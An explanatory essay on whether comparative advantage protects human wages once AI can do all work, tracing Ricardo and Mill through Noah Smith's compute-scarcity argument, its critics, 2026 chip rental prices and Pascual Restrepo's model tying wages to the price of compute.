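# Comparative advantage and human bargaining power when AI systems command the scarce resources

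## What comparative advantage says and how markets set wages

Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at producing everything. Economists developed it to explain trade between countries, but it applies equally to two people who share a workshop. People often cite it in response to the fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all the economically valuable work that people do, will leave humans with nothing to sell. They argue that it guarantees humans a place in the economy. The principle does imply that people would have something to trade, but it does not determine what they would earn, and it assumes that they keep the land, tools and energy they work with.

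A party has an absolute advantage in a good when it produces more of that good than another party does from the same input. It has a comparative advantage when it has the lower opportunity cost, meaning it gives up a less valuable alternative to produce the good, whichever party is better at producing it. An Econlib article of May 2026 illustrates these ideas with a weaver's household in Lancashire in the 1800s. The master is better than the apprentice at every task, but an hour the master spends winding yarn is an hour away from the loom, where only a master can keep the pace the merchant demands. The apprentice therefore has the comparative advantage in winding and winds the bobbins. The case for human work under limited compute starts from a similar shortage, since an AI system has limited compute (the computing capacity it runs on) just as the master has limited time.

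### Ricardo's cloth and wine

The English economist David Ricardo published the standard example of comparative advantage in 1817, in his chapter *On Foreign Trade*. England needs 100 men for a year to make one lot of cloth and 120 to make one lot of wine. Portugal needs 90 men for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine, so it has the absolute advantage in both. But making the wine takes England as much labor as making 1.2 lots of cloth, while it takes Portugal only as much as making 0.89 of a lot. If Portugal makes the wine, England makes the cloth and they swap one lot for the other, England gets its wine for the work of 100 men instead of 120, and Portugal gets its cloth for the work of 80 instead of 90.

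Workers in the less productive country, here England, stay employed because they accept lower pay. Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum (2012) calculate in *Putting Ricardo to Work* that the English wage must be between two thirds and nine tenths of the Portuguese wage for both countries to have work. Above that range, Portugal makes both goods more cheaply and English workers sit idle, while below it the reverse happens.

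### A person, a unit of compute and the price of a meal

Suppose that in one hour a unit of compute can write 20 reports or run kitchen robots that cook 6 meals, while a person can write 1 report or cook 3 meals.

| | Reports per hour | Meals per hour | Opportunity cost of one meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of compute | 20 | 6 | 3.33 reports |
| One person | 1 | 3 | 0.33 reports |

In an hour, a person can write 1 report or cook 3 meals, while one unit of compute can write 20 reports or cook 6 meals. The AI side, meaning whoever owns the compute, is therefore twenty times as good at reports and twice as good at meals. But it gives up 20 ÷ 6 = 3.33 reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up a third of a report, so the person should cook. If one person switches from reports to meals for an hour, output falls by 1 report and rises by 3 meals. If one unit of compute then switches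 from meals to reports for half an hour, output falls by those 3 meals and rises by 10 reports. The same hours now yield the same number of meals and 9 more reports.

The price of a meal determines how the 9 reports are divided. If a meal trades for *p* reports, a person who cooks 3 meals an hour earns 3*p* reports an hour. At a price of 0.33, the person earns 1 report, the same as they could have written alone, and the AI side takes the whole gain. At a price of 1, the person earns 3 reports. At 3.33, the person earns 10, and the owner of the compute is no better off than if the machines had done the cooking. Outside that range, one side stops trading.

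In his essay *Of the Laws of Interchange between Nations*, John Stuart Mill asked where in the range the price would settle, a question Ricardo never took up. In his example, 10 yards of cloth cost as much labor as 15 yards of linen in England and as much as 20 in Germany. If the two countries trade 10 yards of cloth for 18 of linen, England gains 3 yards on every 15 and Germany saves 2 on every 20. England gains nothing at 15, and Germany gains nothing at 20. Mill argued that demand in both countries sets the price, because the price has to move until the imports each country wants are equal in value. He thought an even split of the gains was more likely than any other single split, but that an uneven split was more likely overall.

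The terms of trade also depend on the parties' relative size. In *The Ricardian Model* (2007), Alan Deardorff explains that when one party is too small to fill the demand for the good it specializes in, the larger party has to make both goods. It will do so only at a price equal to its own opportunity cost, which leaves it indifferent between them. Suppose there are 100 people and 1,000 units of compute, and buyers want 3,000 meals an hour. The people can cook 300. Compute has to supply the other 2,700, which takes 450 units, while the remaining 550 units write 11,000 reports. Owners will run some machines in kitchens and others on reports only if an hour of either earns the same, so 6 meals must trade for 20 reports. A meal therefore trades for 3.33 reports, and each person, cooking 3 meals an hour, earns the equivalent of 10 reports an hour.

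In this bare model, then, the person benefits from a large AI side. Deardorff draws the same conclusion for two countries that each specialize, where growth in one country's labor force benefits its partner and hurts the growing country. The person's gain depends on the machines needing nothing that people need. It also comes only from being able to buy more reports with each meal, since the person earns 3 meals an hour with or without trade.

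### What the principle proves and what it leaves open

Given the resources each side already holds, both do at least as well by trading as in autarky, where each produces only for itself. Neither side has to trade, and each can still make whatever it made before, so it accepts only terms that leave it no worse off. Deardorff's list of assumptions shows how much this simple version takes as given: there is one input, in fixed supply, that moves freely between industries but never between countries; output is proportional to input; and every market is perfectly competitive.

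Autarky is an odd baseline for someone who has a job today, because almost nobody lives in it. Paul Samuelson (2004), in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*, showed that a country can lose much of its income while the principle of comparative advantage still holds. In his example, trade with China doubles American real income per head, from 0.5 to 1.0 on his index. If China then becomes four times as productive in the good it already exports, Americans gain again, because their imports get cheaper. But if China improves at the good that America exports, raising its output per worker from 0.05 to 0.8, the two countries' opportunity costs become equal. Trade stops, and American income falls back to 0.5, which is no lower than in autarky but half of what it was with trade.

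The same thing can happen to the cook. If compute gets ten times better at reports, writing 200 an hour and still cooking 6 meals, the AI side gives up 33.3 reports for each meal it cooks, and the person's pay rises from 10 reports an hour to 100. If compute instead gets ten times better at meals, cooking 60 an hour and still writing 20 reports, it gives up only 0.33 reports per meal, the same as the person does, and the person's pay falls from 10 reports an hour to 1. Both changes are progress in AI. Which comes first, and by how much, depends on the technology and can't be derived from the principle.

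Comparative advantage does not determine the number of jobs either. Paul Krugman (1996), in *Ricardo's difficult idea*, an essay that defends comparative advantage against its critics, points out that the textbook model assumes full employment. Economists justify the assumption by the economy's long-run tendency to correct itself, or by central banks that steer employment. Samuelson says bluntly that in a Ricardian model nobody stays out of work in the long run, because the wage falls until everyone has a job. Real people may decline to work at that wage, and the law may forbid it. If the market wage is 10 reports an hour and the legal minimum is 12, an employer would lose 2 reports on every hour of a person's work, and so does not hire.

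Comparative advantage also depends on each side keeping its resources, which Ricardo acknowledged more openly than many who cite him. He wrote that it would "undoubtedly be advantageous to the capitalists of England", and to consumers in both countries, to make the wine and the cloth in Portugal and move English capital and labor there. He thought this didn't happen because men of property were reluctant to send their wealth abroad and live under unfamiliar laws, but an investor choosing between a workshop and a data center has no such reluctance.

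People disagree about whether the principle fails once capital can move. In 2004 the US senator Charles Schumer and the economist Paul Craig Roberts argued that it depends on capital being immobile. Cafe Hayek's *Factor Mobility, Absolute Advantage, and Comparative Advantage* (2018) discusses their claim. Ricardo's own footnote suggests that they went too far. He imagined two men, one of whom was a third better at making shoes and a fifth better at making hats, and concluded that the better man should make shoes and the other hats. These men could live on the same street, where capital moves freely. The rule about who should make what still holds, because each man keeps his skill. But when capital can move, the hatter is no longer assured of a workshop. Similarly, a person can cook 3 meals an hour only with a kitchen, fuel and ingredients. If owners of compute outbid people for inputs that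 both need, the person does worse in autarky and so has a worse outside option, meaning what a party gets if a negotiation fails.

### How a competitive market arrives at a wage

In the meals example a person always adds 3 meals an hour. In real workplaces the amount varies, so economists use the marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of an input. If a kitchen serves 100 meals an hour with four cooks and 112 with five, the marginal product of the fifth cook is 12 meals. If each meal brings in $2 after the cost of ingredients, the fifth cook adds $24 an hour. Competition pushes the wage to that figure, because a rival will outbid a kitchen that pays less, and a kitchen that pays more loses money on the hire. All five cooks earn $24 an hour, even though their average output is 22.4 meals, because the kitchen would lose only 12 meals if any one of them left.

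Recent models of AI and pay use the same rule. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) derives the wage of each group of workers as that group's marginal product. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms combine people with AI. A worker with exactly the AI's capabilities saves a firm the cost of one machine, so the firm will bid that amount for the worker.

The five cooks together earn the value of 60 of the 112 meals, so the kitchen's labor share is 54 percent. A country's labor share is the part of national income or output that goes to workers. The labor share can fall without anyone taking a pay cut. In Krugman's example, a factory makes 10 tons of cheese and pays wages worth 6 tons, a share of 60 percent. If output rises to 12 tons and wages stay the same, the share drops to 50 percent. If wages instead rise to 6.6 tons, workers are richer, but their share still falls, to 55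 percent.

How far cheaper AI moves the labor share depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input replaces another when their relative prices change. A formula in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labor markets in developing economies, makes this exact. A firm that minimizes its costs chooses the ratio of AI to labor

M / L = [ θ / (1 − θ) × W / p ]^σ

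where M is the amount of AI, L the amount of labor, W the wage, p the price of AI, θ the weight of AI in production and σ the elasticity. Suppose that a firm spends equal amounts on labor and AI, and that the price of AI halves while the wage stays put. With σ = 2 the firm uses four times as much AI per worker, and labor's part of the spending falls from 50 to 33 percent. With σ = 0.5 it uses only 1.4 times as much, and labor's part rises to 59 percent. At σ = 1 nothing changes. The same fall in price can therefore hurt labor's share or help it, and only measurement can tell which.

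How an input's price behaves also depends on whether anyone can make more of it. Reproducible factors are inputs that investment can multiply, such as chips, robots or power plants. If servers that cost $4,000 to build sell for $10,000, manufacturers build more of them until the price falls back towards $4,000. Land and minerals are fixed factors, because investment can't create more of them. If the rent on a hectare rises from $400 to $1,000, nobody can manufacture another hectare, and the landowner keeps the increase. Ricardo's preface to the *Principles* divides an economy's output into rent for landowners, profit for owners of capital and wages for workers, in proportions that shift with soil fertility, capital accumulation, population and skill.

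None of these mechanisms keeps wages from falling below subsistence, the lowest wage that buys what a person needs to stay alive. Ricardo's chapter on wages uses a related concept, the "natural price" of labor, which also covers raising enough children to keep the number of workers constant. He distinguished it from the market price that workers actually get. Suppose that a day's shelter and heating cost 40 reports. A cook who earns 10 reports an hour can pay for them with four hours of work. After compute becomes ten times better at cooking, the cook earns 1 report an hour, and a ten-hour day covers only a quarter of the bill. By the standard of comparative advantage, the cook has lost nothing by trading, because the cook would also get 1 report an hour without trade.

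## How limited compute could keep people employed

The cook in the last example lost most of their pay because compute got better at cooking while its other use, writing reports, earned no more than before. The economics blogger Noah Smith thinks compute will usually be more valuable in other uses than in doing a person's job. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he accepts that AI may one day beat people at every task but argues that most people could still have good jobs, many of them much like the jobs of 2024.

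### Smith's argument

Smith starts from limits that apply to one producer but not another. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still hires the secretary, for the same reason that the master weaver leaves the winding to an apprentice. AI is limited by compute, which people don't need to do their work. However much compute the world builds, the supply at any moment is finite, so its owners have to choose where to use it. Smith expects them to choose the uses that pay best and leave the rest to people.

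When Smith republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he wrote that most readers had mistaken a possibility for a promise. He explained that good jobs could survive if something limits the total amount of AI without limiting people in the same way. A shortage of compute would do that, and so would a law that caps the energy and land data centers may use. He favors some such law because people need energy too, and the owners of AI could otherwise outbid them for it.

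His example is a one-hour doctor's appointment. An AI doctor provides $1,000 of value and a human doctor $200, but the compute the AI uses could earn $2,000 in electrical engineering. An owner who sends the AI to the patient gives up $2,000 to gain $1,000. If the human sees the patient and the AI does the engineering, together they produce $2,200, so the human doctor keeps the job even though the AI would provide five times as much value in it.

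### When compute's next-best use is worth less

The result depends on the engineering work being worth $2,000. Owners of compute take on the most valuable engineering first, and as they add compute they move on to jobs worth $1,500, then $1,200. If the best remaining job is worth $900, that is the opportunity cost of an appointment, however much the earlier jobs earned. Using the AI to see the patient then gains $1,000 and gives up only $900.

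A patient who pays $900 to rent the compute for an AI appointment worth $1,000 comes out $100 ahead. A human doctor who charges $150 for an appointment worth $200 leaves the patient only $50 ahead, so the patient chooses the AI. The doctor can win the patient back only by charging less than $100.

| Value of compute's best other use | Patient's gain from the AI doctor | Most the human doctor can charge |
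|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | None, as it costs more than it is worth | $200 |
| $900 | $100 | $100 |
| $850 | $150 | $50 |
| $800 | $200 | $0 |

If the compute costs less than $800, a patient would turn down a human appointment even if it were free. The doctor's fee falls this fast because a patient can't replace one good appointment with five poor ones. In contrast, if a person cooks a fifth as much as a machine, a kitchen can hire five people instead, and each can earn up to a fifth of the machine's rent, or $160 when the compute costs $800. Economists who derive a formal ceiling on wages from the price of compute have work like cooking in mind.

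### Whether growing wealth keeps compute expensive

Many readers told Smith that he underestimated how cheap compute would become. In an update to the essay, he answers that his argument holds however much compute there is. More AI makes society richer, and people's extra spending raises the price of whatever AI does best. The opportunity cost of using AI for anything less valuable therefore also rises, in Smith's words "without limit".

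This works if the amount of compute stays fixed. Suppose people become twice as rich and will pay twice as much for everything. The last engineering job rises in value from $900 to $1,800, the AI appointment from $1,000 to $2,000, and the human one from $200 to $400. The human doctor can now charge up to $200 instead of $100.

But in Smith's story the new wealth comes from having more compute, which also lets the owners go further down their list of jobs. Richer customers raise the value of every job on the list, while extra compute makes the last job the owners reach a less valuable one. Smith considers only the first effect in his reply, but together the two could raise or lower the price of compute.

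High prices also lead builders to add compute. Suppose the chips, power and buildings behind the AI doctor cost $50 an hour. While that compute rents for $900, anyone who adds more of it makes a profit of $850 an hour, so builders keep adding it until its least valuable job is worth about $50 an hour. If customers then become richer, builders add compute until the price is back near $50. The AI appointment would still be worth at least $1,000 but would cost $50, and no human doctor could compete at any fee. Compute can therefore be cheap even if, as Smith says, it is finite at every moment.

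The price of computing power will stay high only if something stops companies from building more. Smith suggests that the constraint could be Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over time, so he infers that the rising cost comes from bottlenecks specific to chipmaking. But a factory that costs twice as much still makes computing power cheaper if it produces more than twice as much.

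Smith also cites a formal model by Korinek and Suh, and his summary of it is more pessimistic than his title. He says that in the model, wages collapse suddenly, though not to zero, when machines take over the last task that only people could do.

### Chip factories, overhead and retraining

In March 2024, the blogger Steve Newman asked Noah Smith why a planetary overlord who cared only about wealth would feed and house inefficient workers, when the same resources could go into chip factories and solar panels that would soon pay for themselves. Smith answered that it depends on the technology, according to emails Newman published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. Smith had earlier pointed him to Rock's Law, but Newman didn't see how it applied. Newman wrote that the world could surely go on building factories, and could build more of the previous kind if the newest became too expensive,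 and Smith agreed.

By the end, Smith and Newman agreed on most points. If nature limits how much AI people can build, there should be plenty of work. A legal limit, for instance on energy for data centers, would have the same effect. Without either limit, governments could share out the wealth, perhaps by nationalizing natural resources. If none of this happens, a large part of the population could end up destitute, although Smith added that this would require AI to replace human skills across the board. Newman didn't expect a serious natural limit. They still disagreed about a forecast for chip manufacturing, which the principle of comparative advantage can't settle.

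Newman's other objections would matter even if compute stayed scarce. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* (2024), he doubts that anyone would choose a human surgeon over an AI with a higher success rate, or let a human drive a delivery van once AIs drive more safely. One of his readers replied that the human would be far cheaper, because the owners of AI would want it for fusion research and curing disease. The reader has a point, because if patients can't get an AI surgeon, their alternative is no operation, and a human surgeon is as useful as today. Newman's objection becomes stronger as compute gets cheaper, and this happens early. In the table, the doctor's fee falls to zero while compute still costs $800.

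The objection that dealing with people takes too much time is harder to answer. Newman expects that an AI could finish many jobs in less time than a customer needs to explain them to a person. The same reader again replied that AI would be too expensive to use that way. But expensive compute doesn't protect human jobs when an AI assigns the work. If the AI needs six minutes to brief a person and check the result, but could do the job itself in four, delegating uses more compute than it saves, and the higher the price of compute, the more money this wastes. People who serve a customer directly, such as hairdressers, would not have this problem.

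Newman also thinks the jobs left to people might change too quickly for them to keep up. Smith agrees this could happen. He imagines that AI takes over medicine and medical schools decline, but ten years later the opportunity cost of using AI for medicine has risen so far that patients need human doctors again.

### Two rules of thumb with opposite answers

Smith and his critics each rely on a pattern that economists have seen many times. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) describes both patterns in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*. The first is that there is no fixed lump of labor, so when a population grows, wages may dip for a while, but people find new things to do and labor keeps its value. The second is the experience curve. When demand for a product grows, its price may jump for a while, but manufacturers expand, learn and end up selling it for less than before.

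AGI would be both a kind of labor and a manufactured product. If the rule about labor holds, the chips, electricity and robots that make up AGI should stay expensive because AGI would keep finding valuable things to do, and people would keep a well-paid niche. If the rule about products holds, those inputs should become cheap, and people would have to compete with a substitute that costs almost nothing. Byrnes complains that debaters tend to pick one rule and ignore the other, and cites the argument over Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* as an example.

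The optimists have good historical evidence. Over the last few centuries, population growth, cities and better transport brought millions of more capable competitors into nearly everyone's labor market. The least skilled workers earned more as a result, since an engineer who works on an assembly line can't teach at a university in the same hours. But high pay can't quickly produce more engineers, who each take over twenty years to raise and train, while a profitable chip factory can add a shift. One of Byrnes's readers also pointed out that an economy could employ nearly all its labor without employing any people, if AI workers count as labor. With 100 AI workers for every person, unemployment could be about 1 percent with every human out of work.

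Byrnes says that the price at any time depends on whether new uses or new supply grow faster. If demand for socks quadruples overnight, their price rises until new factories bring it back down. With AGI, demand would keep growing because the AGIs would start companies and look for new uses. Supply and demand would both grow rapidly, and he concludes that the world economy would grow by far more than 100 percent a year. That contradicts a third rule, that economies never grow so fast, and he argues that nobody can accept all three at once.

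Wages could be very low even during explosive growth. Byrnes guesses, from estimates of how much a human brain computes, that the compute for an AGI worker would cost well under $0.10 an hour at today's prices, though he adds that nobody knows. A person who had to match that would earn less than a dollar in a ten-hour day. Another reader objected that this figure means little on its own, because goods made by AI would get cheaper too. A dollar might then buy a lot of software and entertainment, but it would buy less housing and food, which also need land.

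### The dispute over David Oks's essay

The argument returned in February 2026, when the writer David Oks published *Why I'm not worried about AI job loss*. Oks argued that AI replaces people only if adding a person to the work no longer improves the result. He expected people to keep improving results for a long time, because the slowest step limits any process, and in most organizations the slow steps are human ones. The blogger claywren quoted and answered him the next day in *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* (2026).

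Claywren accepts much of what Oks says about work today, but objects that his test leaves out how many jobs there will be, what they will pay and who will own the AI. Someone who improves a firm's output by $2 an hour passes Oks's test, but in a competitive market earns at most $2 an hour. Even today, being able to do useful work doesn't guarantee a living wage. Some people with severe disabilities could find a job only at a wage below the legal minimum, and they depend on public support instead.

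The test can also give different results for people in the same office. Claywren cites payroll data showing that after late 2022, employment fell 13 percent relative to others for workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers held steady or grew. Claywren calls this kind of evidence inconclusive because much else changed in those years. The evidence also concerns AI that still needs people, so it can't show what would happen once AI does everything better.

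In the comments, a reader defended the principle of comparative advantage but granted that wages could be "arbitrarily low", and thought the outcome would depend on whether wages fell faster than the prices of the goods people buy. Another reader replied that opportunity cost drops to zero when owners can double the number of AIs and do both jobs. It would not fall all the way to zero, because the second set of AIs still needs chips and power. But adding AIs does let owners avoid choosing between the two jobs, a choice on which Smith's argument rests, and the cost of the extra chips determines how often they do so.

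### What compute cost in 2026

Compute became scarcer in 2026, judging by the hourly rent of AI chips. In April, The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026) reported that one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips rented for $4.08 an hour, up from $2.75 two months earlier. By October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* (2026), rents had risen since January by 120 percent for the B200, a Blackwell chip, 160 percent for the older H200 and 35 percent for the still older H100. The older chips' rents rose even though chips normally lose value as they age.

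Estimates of the rise vary by source. The October figures come from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, using data from the compute broker Ornn, a start-up. The firm's crypto arm led a funding round for Ornn, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* (2026). Data from Ornn's rival Silicon Data show the B200's rental price rising roughly 15 percent, from just under $5 an hour in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August, as the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). Measures differ even for the same chip in the same week. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100 deals in mid-October were priced at $2.74 an hour, while the typical advertised price was $3.53.

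AI companies also rationed compute. The Decoder reported that OpenAI closed its video generator Sora, partly to free compute for coding and business products, and that the programming site GitHub limited use of its AI assistant. Later in the year OpenAI merged the allowances for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* (2026) describes subscribers who used up a five-hour allowance within minutes. Large customers had more choice. Michael Parekh's *AI: Anthropic's Hard Cap vs OpenAI's Soft Touch* (2026) relays a report that Anthropic ended their discounts once they reached the usage limit in their contracts, while OpenAI cut its prices.

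The closure of Sora is an example of Smith's mechanism, in which an owner of scarce compute drops a less valuable use for a more valuable one. But the more valuable use was programming, which is among the better-paid kinds of work that people do. If Smith is right, people will keep the jobs where compute adds the least value, but those aren't necessarily the jobs that pay well now.

A chip's hourly rent is also a poor guide to what a piece of work costs, because one chip can do a lot in an hour. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) estimates that a firm that rents chips to run a freely downloadable model pays $0.12 to $0.35 per million tokens of output, if it keeps the chips fully busy. For a whole task, the cheapest such model costs about a fifth as much as a comparable closed model. If an hour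 of a person's work took a million tokens, the compute would cost 12 to 35 cents, close to Byrnes's guess. Few firms keep their chips busy all the time, and these models can't yet do most jobs from start to finish. But for the tasks they can do, compute was still very cheap compared with a human wage after months of rising rents.

The companies responded to the shortage by adding computing capacity. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion through 2045 to compute and chips and aims to double its computing power in 2027, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* (2026). For now, expansion is making chips more expensive. The price of one Nvidia workstation chip rose from about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 to $16,000 by August 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* (2026),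 and the research firm TrendForce expects memory chips to stay in short supply through 2027. Rising prices and continued shortages support Smith's argument, at least for a year or two.

Some rents fell late in the year. Namrata Sen (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that SpaceX, which rents out computing capacity, cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. SpaceX was also seeking a new tenant, at around $5 an hour, for some 50,000 H200s that Anthropic no longer wanted. That price was below the $6.53 others were paying but above the $4.56 that Jeong Seung-pil gave for early September in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said rents for large, well-connected groups of chips were still rising, according to Trading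 Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* (2026).

Both sides of the argument expect high compute prices while demand exceeds supply, so a year of high prices can't show which side is right. Smith's argument holds only if the shortage outlasts the building boom. Two investors told Newcomer that they had turned down deals with compute-trading start-ups because they weren't sure the shortage would last.

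## Why wages would be tied to the price of compute

Noah Smith's case for well-paid human work depends on compute staying scarce. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo asks what people would earn if compute kept growing and AI could do every kind of work. In his model, people can still find jobs, but their wage can't exceed the price of the compute that would do the same work, and almost all income goes to the owners of compute. These are long-run results, and the economy could take a long time to get near them. Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

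### Work by people and work by compute

Restrepo uses a task model, in which output comes from many kinds of work and either people or machines do each one, whichever is cheaper. For any one kind of work, he writes

X = L + Q / α

where X is the total amount of that work, L is the hours people put in, Q is the compute assigned to it and α is the compute needed to replace one hour of a person's work. In the reports-and-meals example, a person cooks 3 meals an hour and a unit of compute cooks 6, so α is 0.5 for cooking. A person writes 1 report an hour and a unit of compute writes 20, so α is 0.05 for reports. If 10 people and 4 units of compute share a kitchen, X is 10 + 4 / 0.5 = 18 hours of human cooking, or 54 meals.

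All these kinds of work together produce the economy's output. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling the amount of every kind of work doubles output.

His first premise is that AGI arrives, which he defines as α becoming finite for every kind of work and then settling at a fixed value. Machines could then replace people in any kind of work, though doing so might not be worthwhile. For physical work, he counts the energy that machines need as part of Q. He also includes work that seems to need a human touch, asking whether an anxious patient would still insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best therapists in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour. Such an AI might need a huge amount of compute, but α would still be finite.

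The second premise is that compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit. Smith relies on compute being finite, while most of Restrepo's results come from its unlimited growth.

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if holding its amount fixed would either stop output from growing or make an extra hour of it ever more valuable. His examples include feeding people, producing energy, advancing science and keeping order. Work is supplementary if the economy can grow forever while the amount of it stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. His suggested examples are crafts, hospitality, design, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics. Both lists are guesses, since the dividing line depends on what people in the future want.

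### Why AI would not leave the cooking to people

As compute grows, AI would eventually take on even the bottleneck work that comparative advantage seems to leave to people. Restrepo's slides for *We Won't Be Missed* give an example in which AI bakes bread and people make wine. More compute means more bread, while the amount of wine stays the same because the number of people doesn't grow with compute. Eventually one more bottle is worth so much bread that the owners of compute do better by making wine as well.

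The same thing happens with reports and meals. Suppose buyers want five reports with every meal. With 100 people and 75 units of compute, each side can specialize, with people cooking 300 meals an hour and compute writing 1,500 reports. If compute grows to 1,000 units and is still used only for reports, it produces 20,000 an hour, 18,500 more than buyers want. If the owners move 370 units to cooking instead, the economy produces 2,520 meals and 12,600 reports an hour.

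This is consistent with Ricardo. Restrepo points out that in the two-country example at least one country will specialize, but not necessarily both. A large enough country makes both goods, as in Deardorff's case of a small country trading with a large one. The people in the example still specialize in cooking, but they are no longer the only cooks, so they can't charge more than 3.33 reports for a meal.

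### What an hour of work is worth

Once compute does some of every kind of work, Restrepo can measure people and machines in the same unit. An hour of a person's work frees α units of compute for use elsewhere. The economy therefore produces as much as it would with no workers and that much more compute. If all work is a bottleneck, the total to divide among the different kinds of work is Q + Σ αL, where Q is now all the compute in the economy and Σ means adding up over every kind of work. With constant returns, doubling this total doubles output, so output is a fixed multiple of it:

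Y = A × (Q + Σ αL)

A is the marginal product of compute, and so also its rent. People add most to output in the work that takes the most compute to replace. The highest α among the things a person can do is that person's compute-equivalent. If CEU stands for the compute-equivalent of each skill and H for the number of people who have it, output and wages are

Y = A × (Q + Σ CEU × H)

W = A × CEU

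An extra unit of compute adds to output but doesn't change wages, because the wage formula doesn't contain Q, the quantity of compute. By contrast, in an economy where production needs both workers and machines, an extra machine makes workers more productive and raises their pay.

In the example, each person's compute-equivalent is the larger of 0.05 and 0.5, so the 100 people count as 50 units of compute and the economy has 1,050 units. A set is one meal with its five reports. One set takes 1/6 + 5/20 = 0.417 units of compute, so a unit yields 2.4 sets and 1,050 units yield 2,520, the same number as before. Each person earns 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2 sets an hour, which is worth 10 reports. If compute grows to 10,000 units, each person still earns 1.2 sets, but labor's share of output falls from 4.8 percent to 0.5 percent.

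If AI then becomes ten times better at cooking, the cook's compute-equivalent drops from 0.5 to 0.05, so the cook's pay falls from 10 reports an hour to 1. An hour's pay still buys 3 meals, but only 0.19 of a full set, down from 1.2, because reports take as much compute to produce as before.

Smith argued that growing wealth would keep pushing up the price of compute. In Restrepo's model, the rent on compute instead falls towards A as compute grows and stays there, because with constant returns the extra compute cancels out the extra spending.

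Wages can still rise if technology makes both people and compute more productive. In an extension of the model, AI also does scientific research, and technology's growth rate equals that of compute divided by β, which measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grows by 50 percent a year and β is 2, technology grows by about 25 percent a year and output by about 75 percent. Restrepo's equations imply that wages would also grow by about 25 percent a year, but because output would grow faster, the share of income going to wages would still fall toward zero.

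### Work that isn't worth automating

Restrepo suggests that AI may never take over much of today's work, but that if all work turns out to be a bottleneck, AI ends up doing some of everything. Fortune (April 2026) reported a more definite version of his argument, that AI won't take over most human work because the work isn't important enough.

Supplementary work doesn't pay well in the model either. Suppose replacing an hour of a portrait painter's time takes half a unit of compute, which could instead write 10 reports. If buyers pay the equivalent of 6 reports for an hour of painting, the owners of compute have no reason to use it for portraits. If the price rose above 10 reports, they would start selling portraits. Painters therefore keep the work to themselves only while it pays less than the compute would earn elsewhere. According to Restrepo, so many people already do this work that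 their wages are too low to justify using compute on it. He expects such jobs to be stable but doesn't expect their pay to grow.

Some buyers may want a human however good the alternative is. In *Discussion*, published with the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give the example of athletes, whose struggle and achievement fans pay to see. No amount of compute could replace them, so Restrepo's first premise would fail for sport. The three economists don't think this would hold back growth, because an economy can grow without more athletes.

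Restrepo answers in his slides that sport and art compete with entertainment made by AI, and that even an art form everyone treasured would provide growing wages for only a few people. This is convincing for performers with a mass audience, because one football match can entertain millions, but less so for childcare or nursing, where each worker looks after only a few people. If families insisted on a human, many people would have jobs whose wages weren't tied to the price of compute. For those jobs, Restrepo has to rely on his therapist example and his guess that people would choose the AI if it were good enough.

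### When labor's share would fall to half

When all work is a bottleneck, labor's share is the compute-equivalent of all workers divided by the sum of that amount and the world's compute. The share is one half when the workers' compute-equivalent equals the world's compute. Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second. He puts the world's computing capacity at 10^21 operations a second and cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10^54.

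The figure for current capacity is out of date. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, measured by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Each H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, so the total was about 3 × 10^22 operations a second. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, which would bring the total to roughly 8 × 10^22 by late 2026. The table compares this total with a world of 8 billion people and assumes that compute keeps growing at the same rate.

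| Operations per second to replace one person | People that compute could replace in late 2026 | Growth in compute before labor's share is half | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 80 million | 100 times | 2031 |
| 10^16 | 8 million | 1,000 times | 2034 |
| 10^18 | 80,000 | 100,000 times | 2038 |

These dates also assume that AGI exists by then, and they depend heavily on growth in compute that may not last. Quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, though it is not statistically significant. If total compute doubled only every two years, the dates in the first and last rows would move to about 2040 and 2060.

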